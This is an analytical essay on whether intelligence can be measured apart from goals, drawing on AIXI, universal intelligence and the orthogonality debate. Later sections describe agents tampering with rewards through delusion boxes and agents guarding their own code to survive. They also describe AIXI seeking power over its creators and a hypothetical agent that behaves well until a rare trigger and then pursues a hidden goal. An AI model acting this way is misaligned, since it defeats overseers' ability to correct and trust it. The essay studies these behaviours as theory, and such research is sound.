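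The computer scientist Richard Sutton takes up the same problem in a short essay, *The Definition of Intelligence*. According to Matuschak's notes on the essay, *Rich Sutton*, Sutton starts from John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. He then asks how anyone can tell whether a system such as a thermostat is trying to achieve something. He answers with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that having a goal depends partly on the observer. A system has a goal when thinking of it that way is useful for understanding it. Someone who lives in a house does best to think of the thermostat as having the goal of keeping the rooms at 20 degrees, while someone repairing it does better to think about the wiring.

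Yudkowsky defines usefulness more precisely. It is useful to treat an agent as having a goal if a message stating the goal and the agent's ability shortens the description of its future behaviour by more than the message's own length. A sequence of 30 coin tosses could have come from a mind that wanted exactly that sequence, but naming the sequence takes 30 bits and saves 30, so the total description gets no shorter. Kosoy's penalty for complicated goals serves the same purpose. Yudkowsky also requires that no simpler description work as well. If a coin always comes up heads, saying so is enough, without adding that the coin wants heads.

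The tester could use the chess player's first thirty games to guess that she wants to lose without anyone noticing, and to estimate how good she is at it. The tester would then predict that her next thirty games will be close and that she will lose them late, against strong and weak opponents alike. A tester who thought she was simply a weak player would expect her to lose quickly to the strong ones. If the first guess predicts the games much better, the tester has good reason to prefer it.

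A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* warns against treating any unlikely success as evidence of a goal. If every optimiser that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimiser being present, even though chance would produce a result that good only once in 1,024 tries. The observer has to compare how well chance and an optimiser each predict the result.

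*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure of goal-directedness for causal models (diagrams of what influences what) and Markov decision processes (a standard model of step-by-step decisions). It adapts a technique from inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers rewards from behaviour. Roughly, the technique is to assume that an agent favours actions that serve a certain utility function but otherwise acts as randomly as possible. An observer can then compare the agent's behaviour with what this assumption predicts.

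Suppose a cat can go into the kitchen or the bedroom, and its owner hides a fish in one of them at random. An observer who knows nothing about cats gives each room a probability of 1/2. If the cat goes to the fish nine times in ten, an observer who assumes it wants fish can give the room with the fish a probability of 0.9, which improves the prediction by about 0.53 bits per choice on average. If the cat always went to the fish, the improvement could reach one bit.

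MacDermott and colleagues can apply their measure to a known utility function, a whole class of candidates, or a set of variables that the agent might care about. A tester who doesn't know what an agent wants can therefore try many possibilities, whereas Everitt and colleagues' later tests with toy blocks start from the goal in the prompt. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that their measure has several desirable properties, and demonstrate their algorithms in small experiments. But being goal-directed is much easier than being intelligent. A thermostat that always turns on the heating in a cold room is as predictable from its goal as the best of the cats.

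### Many goals for the same behaviour

Watching an agent for longer will rule out some goals, but others will always fit. A utility function that gives every outcome the same number fits any behaviour, because an agent with that function can never do better or worse. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes another kind of function, which can be tailored to any agent by rewarding it for doing exactly what it does. Under that function, the agent's own policy is the best possible one, whatever the agent believes. The chess player's function would give the highest score to the move she would play in each position she might meet.

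More natural goals can be just as hard to separate, because choices depend on beliefs as well as desires. A woman pays a dollar for a raffle ticket. She may think she has one chance in a hundred of a prize that is worth $200 to her, or one chance in fifty of a prize that is worth $100. Either way, the ticket is worth $2 to her, so she buys it. Kosoy suggests that when researchers don't know an agent's beliefs, they should try to recover only the product of probability and utility.

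An agent's competence is also uncertain. A player who loses every game might want to lose and choose her moves well, or she might want to win and always choose the worst move. A measure based on her own goal would give her a very high score in the first case and a very low one in the second. But her moves would be the same in both cases, so no number of games would show which score she should get.

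Kosoy reports that Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann used arguments of this kind to conclude that we can hardly ever infer an agent's utility function from its behaviour alone. She disagrees, because utility functions tailored to fit a policy are about as complicated as the policy itself. Her formula penalises that complexity, so they score around zero or less. To infer a goal, she would choose a utility function that gives the agent its highest score, or close to it. The perverse player would then count as skilled at losing, as long as that is the simpler explanation of her games.

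She doesn't expect this to work for everything. A rock has no single right utility function, and changing the reference machine could easily change the answer. She expects the answer to be more stable for very capable agents, and conjectured that in the extreme case, if the same policy is AIXI's best for two utility functions, the two should be the same near any given history, apart from a change of scale and a constant. Her post now has a note that the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true. Preferring simple utility functions therefore rules out the most contrived goals, but nobody has proved that a capable agent's behaviour leaves only one reasonable candidate.

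*Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, a forum post, suggests rewriting Legg and Hutter's measure in terms of utility functions. When the agent's own utility function is unknown, it suggests averaging over all of them, with more weight on the simpler ones. This removes the need to know the agent's goal, but the result no longer measures how well the agent achieves it. The chess player would get credit for winning, for drawing, and for capturing as many pawns as possible, even though she doesn't want to do most of these things.

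### One scale for different goals?

The orthogonality thesis is meaningful only if agents with different goals can have the same level of intelligence. Bits look promising as a common unit, and they work in matched cases. The agent that wants all ten switches up and the agent that wants them all down can each score 10 bits on the same panel. This comparison at least makes sense, though someone may object that scoring agents by their own goals builds in the equality.

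This comparison makes less sense when one goal is easier than the other. Suppose an agent wants the first switch up and doesn't care about the other nine. Half of all settings satisfy it completely, so it can never score more than 1 bit, however intelligent it is. An agent that wants a particular setting for every switch on ten such panels can score 100 bits. If bits measured intelligence, an agent with a modest goal could not be highly intelligent, and the orthogonality thesis would be false just because modest goals limit the score. Bostrom's paperclip maker could score far higher than his counter of sand grains on Boracay because it wants to rearrange more of the universe.

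Dividing each agent's bits by the most it could get would put the agent with the modest goal level with the others, at 100%. But anything that satisfies an easy goal would then get the maximum score, as the rock did when utilities ran from 0 to 1. The percentage, unlike the number of bits, doesn't reflect how demanding the agent's goal is.

Kosoy's penalty for complexity can also give equally strong performances different scores. Suppose two agents each do better than all but one in 2⁶⁰⁰ random policies, but one has a goal and beliefs that take 150 bits to describe and the other has a goal and beliefs that take 550. Under those interpretations, they score 450 and 50. The second agent could still reach 450, but only by doing better than all but one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ random policies. An agent with a complicated goal can therefore score highly, but it has to perform better to do so. The penalty is meant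 to exclude contrived goals, and it seems a poor guide to which of two real agents is cleverer.

Another approach is to score agents on how well they achieve what nearly all of them would find useful. *Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals*, an online essay, points out that a paperclip maximiser isn't stupid just because it makes few staples. A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser would both want energy, and both might learn to harness the stars. The essay therefore proposes, as a rough definition, that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals, which are goals that would help with almost any final goal. A tester could then compare the two maximisers without having to compare paperclips with staples.

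But some final goals need much more energy than others. The chess player, who needs only a board, an opponent and an entry fee, would score fairly low. According to the essay, an agent in a great hurry would also score badly because it would not stop to gather resources, and so would one that wanted to die as soon as possible. The essay also describes agents whose goals would give them an unusually high score. They believe in Newton's physics and happen to want arrangements of matter that are, unknown to them, working quantum computers, so they would become more powerful than their rivals by accident. On this measure, then, intelligence and goals are not fully independent.

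The essay acknowledges that it is hard to say what a final goal is. An agent built around a written utility function has an obvious one, but a mouse's brain may contain something more like a running estimate of how good each situation is. These estimates depend on each other. If an animal at a fork can go left or right and stay there, the value of the fork has to equal the value of the better side. A researcher can freely change the value of either side, but changing the value of the fork alone would make the estimates inconsistent. The essay suggests first finding agents of equal intelligence and then studying how they differ, in the hope that the difference will look like a goal. This seems a reasonable way to study real minds, but it requires a measure of intelligence that works before anyone knows the agents' goals.

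A tester could compare agents more fairly by giving them all the same obstacle, with each agent's own goal as the prize. She could lock the first switch down and release it only when the agent that wants it up has solved a difficult puzzle. She could also withhold the chess player's next opponent until the player solves the same puzzle. A clever agent with a modest goal would then have a reason to use its abilities, and a machine that could only push on the switch would fail. The tester would need to know what each agent wants and be able to withhold it, and the agents would have to believe that she will keep her word. The method would not work on someone whose final goal was to never solve a puzzle. Where it did work, the scores would be comparable because every agent would be scored on the puzzle, a task the tester had assigned.

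## Does a high score on assigned goals show that able agents with any final goal could exist?

If one agent does well at almost any task a tester sets, some other agent could presumably have the same abilities and pursue one of those tasks for its own sake. Armstrong makes roughly this argument for the orthogonality thesis, using AIXI, the ideal reward maximiser with the highest universal intelligence. His argument has a gap, because an agent that wants a reward doesn't necessarily want what the reward is for. A fairly simple change to the agent narrows the gap, but even then a high score guarantees good results only for very simple goals.

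### Armstrong's argument from AIXI

Armstrong asks readers to imagine every possible algorithm and consider whether, for any given goal, at least one highly intelligent algorithm has it. He takes a measurable goal, such as making paperclips, and pairs it with a signal that rewards the agent when it achieves the goal and gives it nothing when it fails. He then gives this signal to AIXI, which is very good at getting rewards of any kind. AIXI will make paperclips if the signal comes from a paperclip counter, and it will switch to staples if the signal comes from a staple counter instead, with no change to its formula. Armstrong concludes that the thesis seems true in the extreme theoretical case. He notes but sets aside the difficulties of measuring a goal, such as how to connect a symbol for paperclips to actual paperclips.

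He ranks AIXI above every other agent at achieving its goals, give or take a fixed constant. That claim is too strong. Hutter's original paper on AIXI, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, describes two environments in which an agent's first move sends it either to heaven, where it gets the full reward from then on, or to hell, where it gets none. The move 0 leads to heaven in one environment, and the move 1 does in the other. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so no single agent can do well in both, a point Hutter repeats in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*.

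*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) proves that, for any reasonable way of discounting later rewards, no agent comes to play optimally in every computable environment, even with unlimited time. AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. But Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal among all computable environments, so this doesn't set AIXI apart. These results don't refute Armstrong's argument, which requires a very able agent for each goal but not the same agent for every goal.

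AIXI could not exist in our universe, since no computer can run it. To reach agents that could exist, Armstrong imagines an unlimited agent like AIXI whose task is to design an AI that fits in the real world and serves the unlimited agent's goal as well as possible. He argues that the designer can be impossible as long as the AI it designs is possible. The thought experiment shows that, among all the programs a given computer could run, one serves the goal best. But that program may not be intelligent. If the goal is to keep one switch up, the designer might choose a program that pushes the switch up and does nothing else. More demanding goals would presumably need cleverer programs, though the thought experiment doesn't prove this.

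Armstrong also argues that to deny the thesis for some goal, someone would have to believe that no efficient real-world algorithm could have the goal, that no training or evolution could produce one that did, and that a human society that badly wanted to build one would still fail after a million years. These claims sound implausible for a goal like making paperclips. As Armstrong says, though, the later claims all follow from the first. They show how much a critic has to deny, but they aren't separate evidence for the thesis.

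### Wanting the signal

Suppose AIXI makes paperclips for the reward from the counter. Its final goal is the reward, and paperclips are an instrumental goal, as wins are for the chess player who needs her sponsor's money. If AIXI learns that it can raise the reading by holding a magnet against the counter, it has no reason to keep making paperclips. The magnet would work equally well on the staple counter. Moving the wire changes what AIXI does for its reward, but its final goal stays the same. So Armstrong's argument shows that able agents with one final goal could have many instrumental goals, while the thesis is about many final goals.

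*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* discusses a similar case, in which an AI seems to have some final goal, X, and tracks its progress with a memory unit called a "utilometer". The AI discovers that it can raise the reading directly and stops pursuing X. The paper argues that people were wrong about the AI's final goal, which was a high reading all along.

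*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* cites earlier work to warn that AIXI's drive for reward would arguably lead it to seek power, even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose to give. This is one of the paper's reasons for looking beyond rewards to a class of agents whose final goals can vary.

### Moving the reward inside

We can narrow the gap by making the reward part of the agent. Take an agent π with a high universal intelligence and hide the tester's rewards from it. In their place, feed it numbers that a rule, g, calculates from its observations and actions so far. Call the combination of π and g the converted agent, π_g. It always takes the action that π would take if a tester had issued the same numbers:

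π_g(action | o₁ a₁ … oₜ) = π(action | o₁ g₁ a₁ … oₜ gₜ)

Here oₜ is the observation at step t, aₜ is the action, and gₜ is the number that g supplies.

Let μ be the environment, and let μ_g be a version of it in which a tester pays rewards according to g. As far as π's inputs go, these two situations are identical. If a computer can calculate g, and the numbers are never negative and never total more than 1, then μ_g is already one of the environments in Legg and Hutter's sum. So

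expected total of g for π_g in μ = V(π, μ_g)

The converted agent pursues g exactly as well as π would have done if a tester had assigned g.

The version of the lever test with punishments gives a simple example. The reward seeker tried the blue lever first and then kept to whichever lever gave rewards. Suppose g gives 0.1 for each red press and −0.1 for each blue one. The converted seeker presses blue once, gets −0.1, and then presses red nine times, whichever world it is in. It now acts like a red-lover, apart from the one blue press it needed to find out which lever g rewards. Its test rewards total 0.8 in world A and −0.8 in world B, so its average score is zero.

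Alexander and Hutter's theorem gives the same result in general. On a symmetric reference machine, any agent that ignores the tester's rewards scores zero, and π_g ignores them by design. We could therefore convert the agent with the highest possible score into one that scores zero but is as good at g as the original would be if rewarded for g. A low score here doesn't show a lack of ability.

Armstrong describes an early version of this construction, an AI whose two parts act like a gunman and the person he threatens. The gunman part measures progress towards a goal and punishes the other part if there is too little. It doesn't need to be clever, because the other part does the planning. Armstrong also compares the parts to a corporation and its employee, with an "internal reward channel" instead of a salary. He adds that if the employee part is anything like a human, it will soon adopt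 the corporation's goals as its own, and the AI will no longer need the corporation part.

A critic could object that π_g doesn't really want g, because its planning part is still working for a numerical reward. The objection has some merit, but it depends on which system we call the agent. In this literature an agent is a rule for choosing actions, and the rule π_g doesn't respond to any outside reward. An observer could best predict what π_g will do by treating g as its goal. The objection is much stronger if the planning part can get the reward without achieving g.

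### How much does the score guarantee?

Since π_g is only as good at g as π would be, we need to know how well an agent with a high score must do at a particular task. We can work this out from Legg and Hutter's definition. Let V*(μ) be the best expected total reward that any agent could get in μ. The shortfall of π in μ is the difference between this and what π gets, so it is never negative. Let D be the weighted sum of the shortfalls:

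D = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × [V*(μ) − V(π, μ)]

A small D means that π scores nearly as well as an imaginary agent that always knew which environment it was in. As no term in the sum is negative, no single term can be larger than D. For any one environment, then, 2^(−K(μ)) times the shortfall is at most D. Multiplying both sides by 2^(K(μ)) gives

shortfall in μ ≤ D × 2^(K(μ))

The table shows what this means for an agent with D = 0.001.

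| Bits needed to describe the environment | D × 2^K | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.032 | Within 0.032 of the best possible total |
| 8 | 0.256 | Within 0.256 |
| 9 | 0.512 | Within 0.512 |
| 10 | 1.024 | None, since a shortfall can never exceed 1 |

The description has to include both the world and g. Ten bits is too few to store two letters of ordinary computer text, so the guarantee doesn't cover anything nearly as complex as a paperclip factory. To guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1 on a 100-bit task, D would have to be below about 8 × 10⁻³².

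No agent can reduce D to zero, because no agent is the best in every environment. Suppose that Hutter's two heaven-or-hell environments each take 10 bits to describe, so each has a weight of 1/1,024, and that their rewards are scaled down to fit the cap. An agent whose first move is 0 gets nothing in one of them, an agent whose first move is 1 gets nothing in the other, and an agent that tosses a coin loses half of the reward in each, on average. The pair therefore adds 1/1,024 to every agent's D. This makes D × 2¹⁰ at least 1, so even for the best possible agent, the formula gives no guarantee about any environment of 10 bits or more. If the two environments took 15 bits each, the guarantee could cover environments of up to 14 bits, but not those of 15 or more.

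This is the worst case, though, in which all of an agent's failures are in one environment. Legg and Hutter observe that an agent with a very high score must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. For example, with D = 0.001, an agent can fail completely in at most one 10-bit environment, because two failures would add almost 0.002 to D. It could fail completely in about a thousand 20-bit environments, but there may be many more of that size. If someone chose a fairly simple g without knowing π's weaknesses, π_g would probably be good at it.

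A supporter of the thesis can also choose a different agent for each goal. Suppose we want an agent that is good at some complicated goal g in a particular world. We could give AIXI starting beliefs that put 99% of the weight on μ_g and spread the rest over all other environments. AIXI's shortfall in μ_g would then be at most 0.01/0.99, or about 0.01, however long the description of g. If its observations didn't fit μ_g, AIXI would lower that probability and keep learning, though by then it might have taken an action it couldn't undo. Such an agent plainly could exist in theory. It is less clear that we should call it highly intelligent, since it starts with a very strong belief that happens to be right.

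### Goals that the agent can observe

The rule g depends only on the agent's own history. It can't represent the goal of the coin player who wants her winnings to reach a charity, because her history is the same whether the money arrives or someone steals it. The closest goal that g can represent might be to receive a thank-you letter. A player with that goal would be pleased by a forged letter and indifferent to a donation that the charity forgot to acknowledge.

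*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) uses utility functions over an agent's perceptions, and calls this perhaps its most philosophically questionable assumption. It compares this to supposing that a person cares about her perception of her family and friends rather than about them. Most human goals of this kind seem to be about the people themselves. Armstrong's phrase "any measurable goal" also leaves some conditions unstated. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* aims to specify exactly which requirements a goal must meet for a sum of rewards to express it.

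The converted agent also has to calculate g at every step, which the tester used to do. Counting red presses takes almost no computation, but if g rated every position in a chess game for elegance, calculating it might take longer than choosing the move. AIXI has unlimited computing power, so this makes no difference to it, but a real agent would have less time left for planning. Universal intelligence doesn't measure the extra time, because it counts rewards per cycle, however long a cycle takes. Armstrong's restricted thesis avoids the worst cases by excluding goals that are too complex for an agent to use.

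### Tampering with the reward

Once g is inside the agent, the agent no longer gains anything by tampering with the tester's counter, but it can still tamper with its own observations. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau model this with a "delusion box", a device between the agent and the world that can change the agent's observations in any way the agent chooses. Every action has two parts, an instruction to the box and a move in the world. They then ask which of several AIXI-like agents would use the box.

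A reward seeker would set the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box being real, and let r be the average reward it expects from honest work if the box is real. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P per step. Not using it gives at most P × r + (1 − P), which assumes full reward if there is no box. Using the box is therefore certain to be the better choice when P is above 1/(2 − r), which is two-thirds if r is 0.5.

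Their goal-seeking agent is closer to π_g. A function of its observations gives it 1 when it appears to have achieved its goal and 0 otherwise, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose that achieving the goal would take ten steps, but three false observations from the box would satisfy the function. If the agent thinks the box works with probability P, the false observations are worth P/8, and actually achieving the goal is worth 1/1,024. The agent will use the box once P exceeds 1/128. To do so, it has to replace what it sees, whereas the reward seeker has to fake only its reward and can still see the world.

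Of the four learning agents compared, only the knowledge-seeking agent would avoid using the box constantly. It values observations it can't predict, and it learns nothing about the world from observations it wrote itself.

Ring and Orseau next allow the environment to rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the only possible programs are the original reward seeker and a "simpleton" that always gets zero reward. The best reward seeker then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its code unchanged, because it can have full reward forever as long as it survives to operate the box. They support this more with informal arguments than with full proofs. If it holds widely, it is a problem for Armstrong, because AIXI would end up guarding its box instead of making paperclips or staples, whichever counter it was connected to.

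*Model-based Utility Functions* proposes a remedy in which the agent first infers a model of its environment from its observations, then calculates utility from the model. Such a paperclip maker would judge a plan by the number of paperclips it expected to exist. It would gain nothing by fooling the counter with magnets, because its model would include the fact that magnets don't make paperclips. The remedy would also help with the coin player's charity, since the model could include money that she never sees again. But the designer has to specify what a paperclip is before the agent has learned its model, and the specification then has to match something in the model.

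Hibbard distinguishes this kind of self-delusion from corrupting the source of the reward. If the reward depended on how satisfied people were, an agent might find it easier to change what people want than to give them what they want now. He suggests judging an outcome by the values people hold at a different time, so that changing their values wouldn't make the outcome count as better.

An agent that can edit its own program might also replace g with something easier. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences and judges the future by its current utility function. A paperclip maker that met this condition would refuse to adopt an easier goal, because it would expect fewer paperclips as a result. The agent π_g doesn't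 meet the condition, because its planning part aims for high numbers and would install an easier g if it could find a way. Solving this problem requires agents whose planning uses the goal directly.

### Agents defined by a utility function

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, replaces the reward with a utility function over the agent's history of actions and observations. The agent considers the histories that might follow from each action and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Dewey also describes value learners, which start without knowing their utility function but have several candidates and a rule for what counts as evidence for each. A kitchen robot might give a 70% probability to the goal of making soup and 30% to making stew, then change these probabilities when the cook comments on the menu.

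Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, study AIXI-like agents that can modify their own code. They obtain four very different agents, including a reward seeker and a knowledge seeker, by making simple changes to the utility function and to the weight the agent gives to different future times, while keeping the same rule for choosing actions. This fairly directly supports Armstrong's idea that one method of planning can serve many goals.

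*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives the idea firmer mathematical support by proving that an optimal policy exists for AIXI with any continuous utility function. AIXI's starting beliefs depend on the complexity of environments, not on the utility function. Two versions of AIXI with different goals would therefore start with the same beliefs and, given the same history, draw the same conclusions. They would differ only in which futures they preferred. This is probably as close as the mathematics comes to holding intelligence fixed while changing the final goal.

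Even an agent's attitude to its own death can vary in this way. Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions after a certain point, which can be interpreted as the possibility that the agent dies there. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action always earns 1. A risky action earns 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the reward arrives. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Always choosing the risky one is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, so an agent that wants reward should prefer the safe action.

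The agent could instead have a utility function that adds a bonus of 1 if the interaction ends at the first step, 1/2 at the second, 1/4 at the third, and so on. Always taking the risk then brings an extra 2/3 on average, for a total of 4/3, and becomes better than always playing safe. The same planner with the same beliefs now chooses to risk its own death. Ring and Orseau's reward seeker does everything it can to survive because of its goal as well as its intelligence.

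Armstrong says that the thesis would be "trivially true" of an AI built around a utility function that its designers could replace. He looks for other arguments because many possible agents, including humans and neural networks, have no separate utility function. One concerns Oracles, AIs that accurately answer questions about the world. If someone built a superintelligent Oracle, they could attach it to a human-level AI with any goal. The human-level AI would use the Oracle to predict the outcome of each of its options, then choose the one that best served its goal. A critic who denies that highly intelligent agents could have a certain goal would have to explain why nobody could build such an Oracle or why it would stop working when attached to an AI with that goal.

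These results still concern idealised agents. No computer could run the general version of AIXI, and its policy is optimal only according to its own beliefs. Leike and Hutter show how badly an agent can do if those beliefs are unfortunate. Dewey's agents and the general version of AIXI also support the thesis because of how they work, not because of their scores on a test of assigned goals.

### In some environment, or in any environment?

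So far, the arguments support only the weak form of the thesis, on which an able agent with a certain goal could exist in some environment. Its supporters can choose an environment with no delusion box and no rivals, but the strong form has to hold in any given environment, including difficult ones.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, which drew this distinction, describes three kinds of environment. In the first, one AI is much more powerful than anyone else, and the paper accepts that the full thesis applies there. In the second, the AI has to care how a few other powerful agents treat it. For example, a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker might form an alliance, but neither could trust the other's promises. Each might therefore rewrite its utility function to give paperclips and thumbtacks equal weight, because it expects this to produce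 more of what it originally wanted. In the third, many equally advanced AIs compete for scarce resources, and one that is even slightly less competitive than its neighbours will die. Agents there would have to give up almost all of their original goals to become attractive allies and dangerous enemies.

A high universal intelligence score can't show that the strong thesis is true. Suppose that in one 20-bit environment, no able agent could pursue paperclips for long. That environment has a weight of about one in a million, so an agent could fail there completely and lose only about 0.000001 from its score. The strong thesis allows few exceptions, but an average can easily stay high despite them. The thesis also concerns many goals in the same world. In Legg and Hutter's sum, each of those goals creates a separate environment, and the complicated environments have hardly any weight.

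A more basic problem is that the paper's AIs change their utility functions only because others can at least partly observe those functions, whereas Legg and Hutter's environments respond only to an agent's actions. If two agents have the same π but different final goals, every environment in the sum treats them identically. The measure therefore leaves out the cases that challenge the strong thesis, unless an agent's actions reveal its goal. Orseau and Ring's environments, which can read an agent's code, would be a better place to look for those cases.

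These cases are a weaker objection to Armstrong's thesis. He says explicitly that he is trying to show only that agents with each combination of intelligence and goals could exist, not that intelligence and goals can vary freely over time. An AI that gives up half of its interest in paperclips was still an intelligent paperclip maker when it made that decision.

### What the tested agent wants

Suppose a tester uses the chess player as π. The tester hides the sponsor's real payments and shows the player false payslips that credit her for every draw. The player needs money to enter tournaments, so she plays for draws and gets them with great skill. Together, the player and the payslips behave like someone who loves drawing at chess, although the player still wants to lose convincingly. Another player, who wanted only money, might draw exactly the same games.

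The construction uses only how π responds to rewards, so it works equally well with either player. It can therefore support the claim that a skilful player who loves draws could exist, even if the tester never learns what the player in the box is playing for.

She might eventually act on her own goal. Suppose she waits for one particular string of observations, which appears only in environments with a combined weight of one in a billion. Until she sees it, she acts as a perfect reward seeker would. Then she stops collecting rewards and pursues her own goal. This can lower her universal intelligence by at most a billionth of a point.

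## Does the answer depend on what "intelligence" means?

If the chess player spent her life learning to lose convincingly, one friend might call her brilliant because she is so good at getting what she wants, while another might call her a fool because losing at chess isn't worth a lifetime's work. They could disagree about her intelligence even if they agreed on every fact about her.

This ambiguity has led to two opposite complaints about the orthogonality thesis. Some critics argue that its defenders use one meaning of "intelligence" to show that advanced AI would be powerful, and another to show that it could have any goal. Others might object that the meaning defenders prefer makes the thesis true by definition, so it tells us nothing.

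### One word with two meanings

The standard argument that AI could wipe out humanity has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, which allows such an AI to have goals that conflict with human survival. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) think that both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The conclusion then doesn't follow, just as Anna keeping her savings in a bank, and the bank of a river being muddy, doesn't mean that her savings are in mud.

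Müller and Cannon argue that "intelligence" means general intelligence in the first premise. Bostrom describes a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans "in virtually all domains of interest", which suggests a mind like ours with much more ability. In the second premise, they argue, the word means instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching a given goal without reflecting on the goal itself. They count Legg and Hutter's definition as instrumental and note that AIXI cannot revise its reward function. A defender might reply that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, but they answer that the thesis would then hold only for the instrumental part of an agent's intelligence, and the other part might still affect its goals.

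They next try using a single meaning throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, they find the orthogonality thesis doubtful, because people reflect on their goals, sometimes revise them, and then act on the new ones. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could wonder whether it was worthwhile, so an agent that surpassed people in nearly every domain should be able to do the same.

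If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first looks doubtful. Programs that play chess and Go far better than any human are no threat to humanity, because they have no information about the world beyond the board. A dangerous program would have to realise that it could win more often by seizing computing power or harming its opponents. Müller and Cannon call this moving to a wider "frame", or view of what is relevant. They ask why a program that could do this would not go on to ask whether winning at Go is worth it.

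Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary superintelligent Go player, AlphaGo+++. In the usual argument, the player could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But it apparently could not work out that stabbing people hurts them, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find this division arbitrary.

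Their examples of wider frames are less convincing. They compare a foot soldier, who follows orders, with a general, who may give up a battle to win the war. The general is more flexible, but she revises only an instrumental goal and never asks whether the war is worth winning. In another example, an adult lets a child win at chess so that they both enjoy the game. Before the game began, this adult probably already cared more about the child than about winning.

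Müller and Cannon consider two ways to repair the argument. Defenders could claim that no goal is better than any other, so an AI could not discover a better one by reflecting. They could also claim that an AI might understand that its goal was bad but have no motivation to change it. Müller and Cannon think both claims need much more support than defenders have given them.

### Häggström's reply

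Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He starts from four possibilities that Müller and Cannon list for an intelligent agent with a bad goal. The agent might be unable to reflect on the goal, might be able to reflect but not do so, might reflect but be unwilling to revise the goal, or might be willing to revise it but not to act on the new one.

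He rejects the first possibility because a superintelligence would have every cognitive ability that people have. He also rejects the last, because in his usage an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. He leaves the second open. People seem to reflect on their lives more than other animals do, so a superintelligence might reflect even more, but this could depend on its design.

His main argument concerns the third possibility. An agent needs a standard to compare two goals. A paperclip maximiser that considers preserving ecosystems instead will still judge that goal by how many paperclips it would produce, so it will usually keep the goal it has.

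Häggström describes an exception. A more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser, reads its code and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor can find. If it obeys, its captor will maintain 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser would obey for the sake of paperclips, at least under the two classical versions of decision theory. This also answers much of the argument about frames, because the maximiser uses only instrumental reasoning to consider its own goals, its captor's intentions and its future self. Häggström cannot think of any aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal, so he is inclined to treat all intelligence as instrumental.

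Häggström then distinguishes two senses in which a thought might be accessible to AlphaGo+++. In the weak sense, the program can consider whether the thought is true. A superintelligence could consider anything that people can. In the strong sense, the program can also conclude that the thought is true. Greater intelligence can make some thoughts less accessible in this sense, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. He argues that the statement "killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal" is also false for a program whose utility depends only on winning at Go.

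This last step is questionable, because the program would presumably know what other people mean by the statement. In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, an online discussion of their paper, Müller and Cannon explain that they meant utility in Jeremy Bentham's sense, in which pleasure is good and pain is bad. They take the orthogonality thesis to imply that an agent cannot even consider such things. A commenter replies that agents can consider anything without being moved by it. Häggström similarly says elsewhere in his paper that the program could agree that killing everyone would reduce the world's pleasure or break the Ten Commandments, and not care.

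His reply succeeds on this point. The orthogonality thesis doesn't limit what an agent can think about. The chess player knows why other people want to win and could probably write a good essay about it, but that doesn't make her want to win.

Häggström is less successful at showing that reflection could not change a final goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a brilliant paperclip maximiser couldn't work out that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it changed its goal for that reason, its real goal had never been just paperclips, but something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal. But we could explain away any change of goal this way. He admits that his answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of the theory he is defending.

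The weaker claim that such agents can exist requires only that, for almost any goal, some possible agent would judge every option by that goal and never give it up. One commenter in the online discussion suggests AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle but would need far more computing power than our universe allows. The reply is that AIXI can't reason about goals at all, so it is not a counterexample.

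That reply seems too quick, because AIXI could predict what a moral philosopher would say about any goal, including its own, if doing so helped it get rewards. But those predictions could not change what it is trying to achieve. If that alone means AIXI is not generally intelligent, then general intelligence includes a willingness to revise one's goals, and Müller and Cannon's conclusion depends on a definition as much as the thesis they criticise does.

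### Would an intelligent agent have to be moral?

Häggström takes one objection to his argument more seriously. It requires that objective moral truths exist, that every sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that every such agent that knows them acts on them. He calls these three claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If all three were true, the paperclip maximiser would give up its goal, unless filling the world with paperclips happened to be morally right. Häggström doubts that they are all true, but he thinks we should give them some probability.

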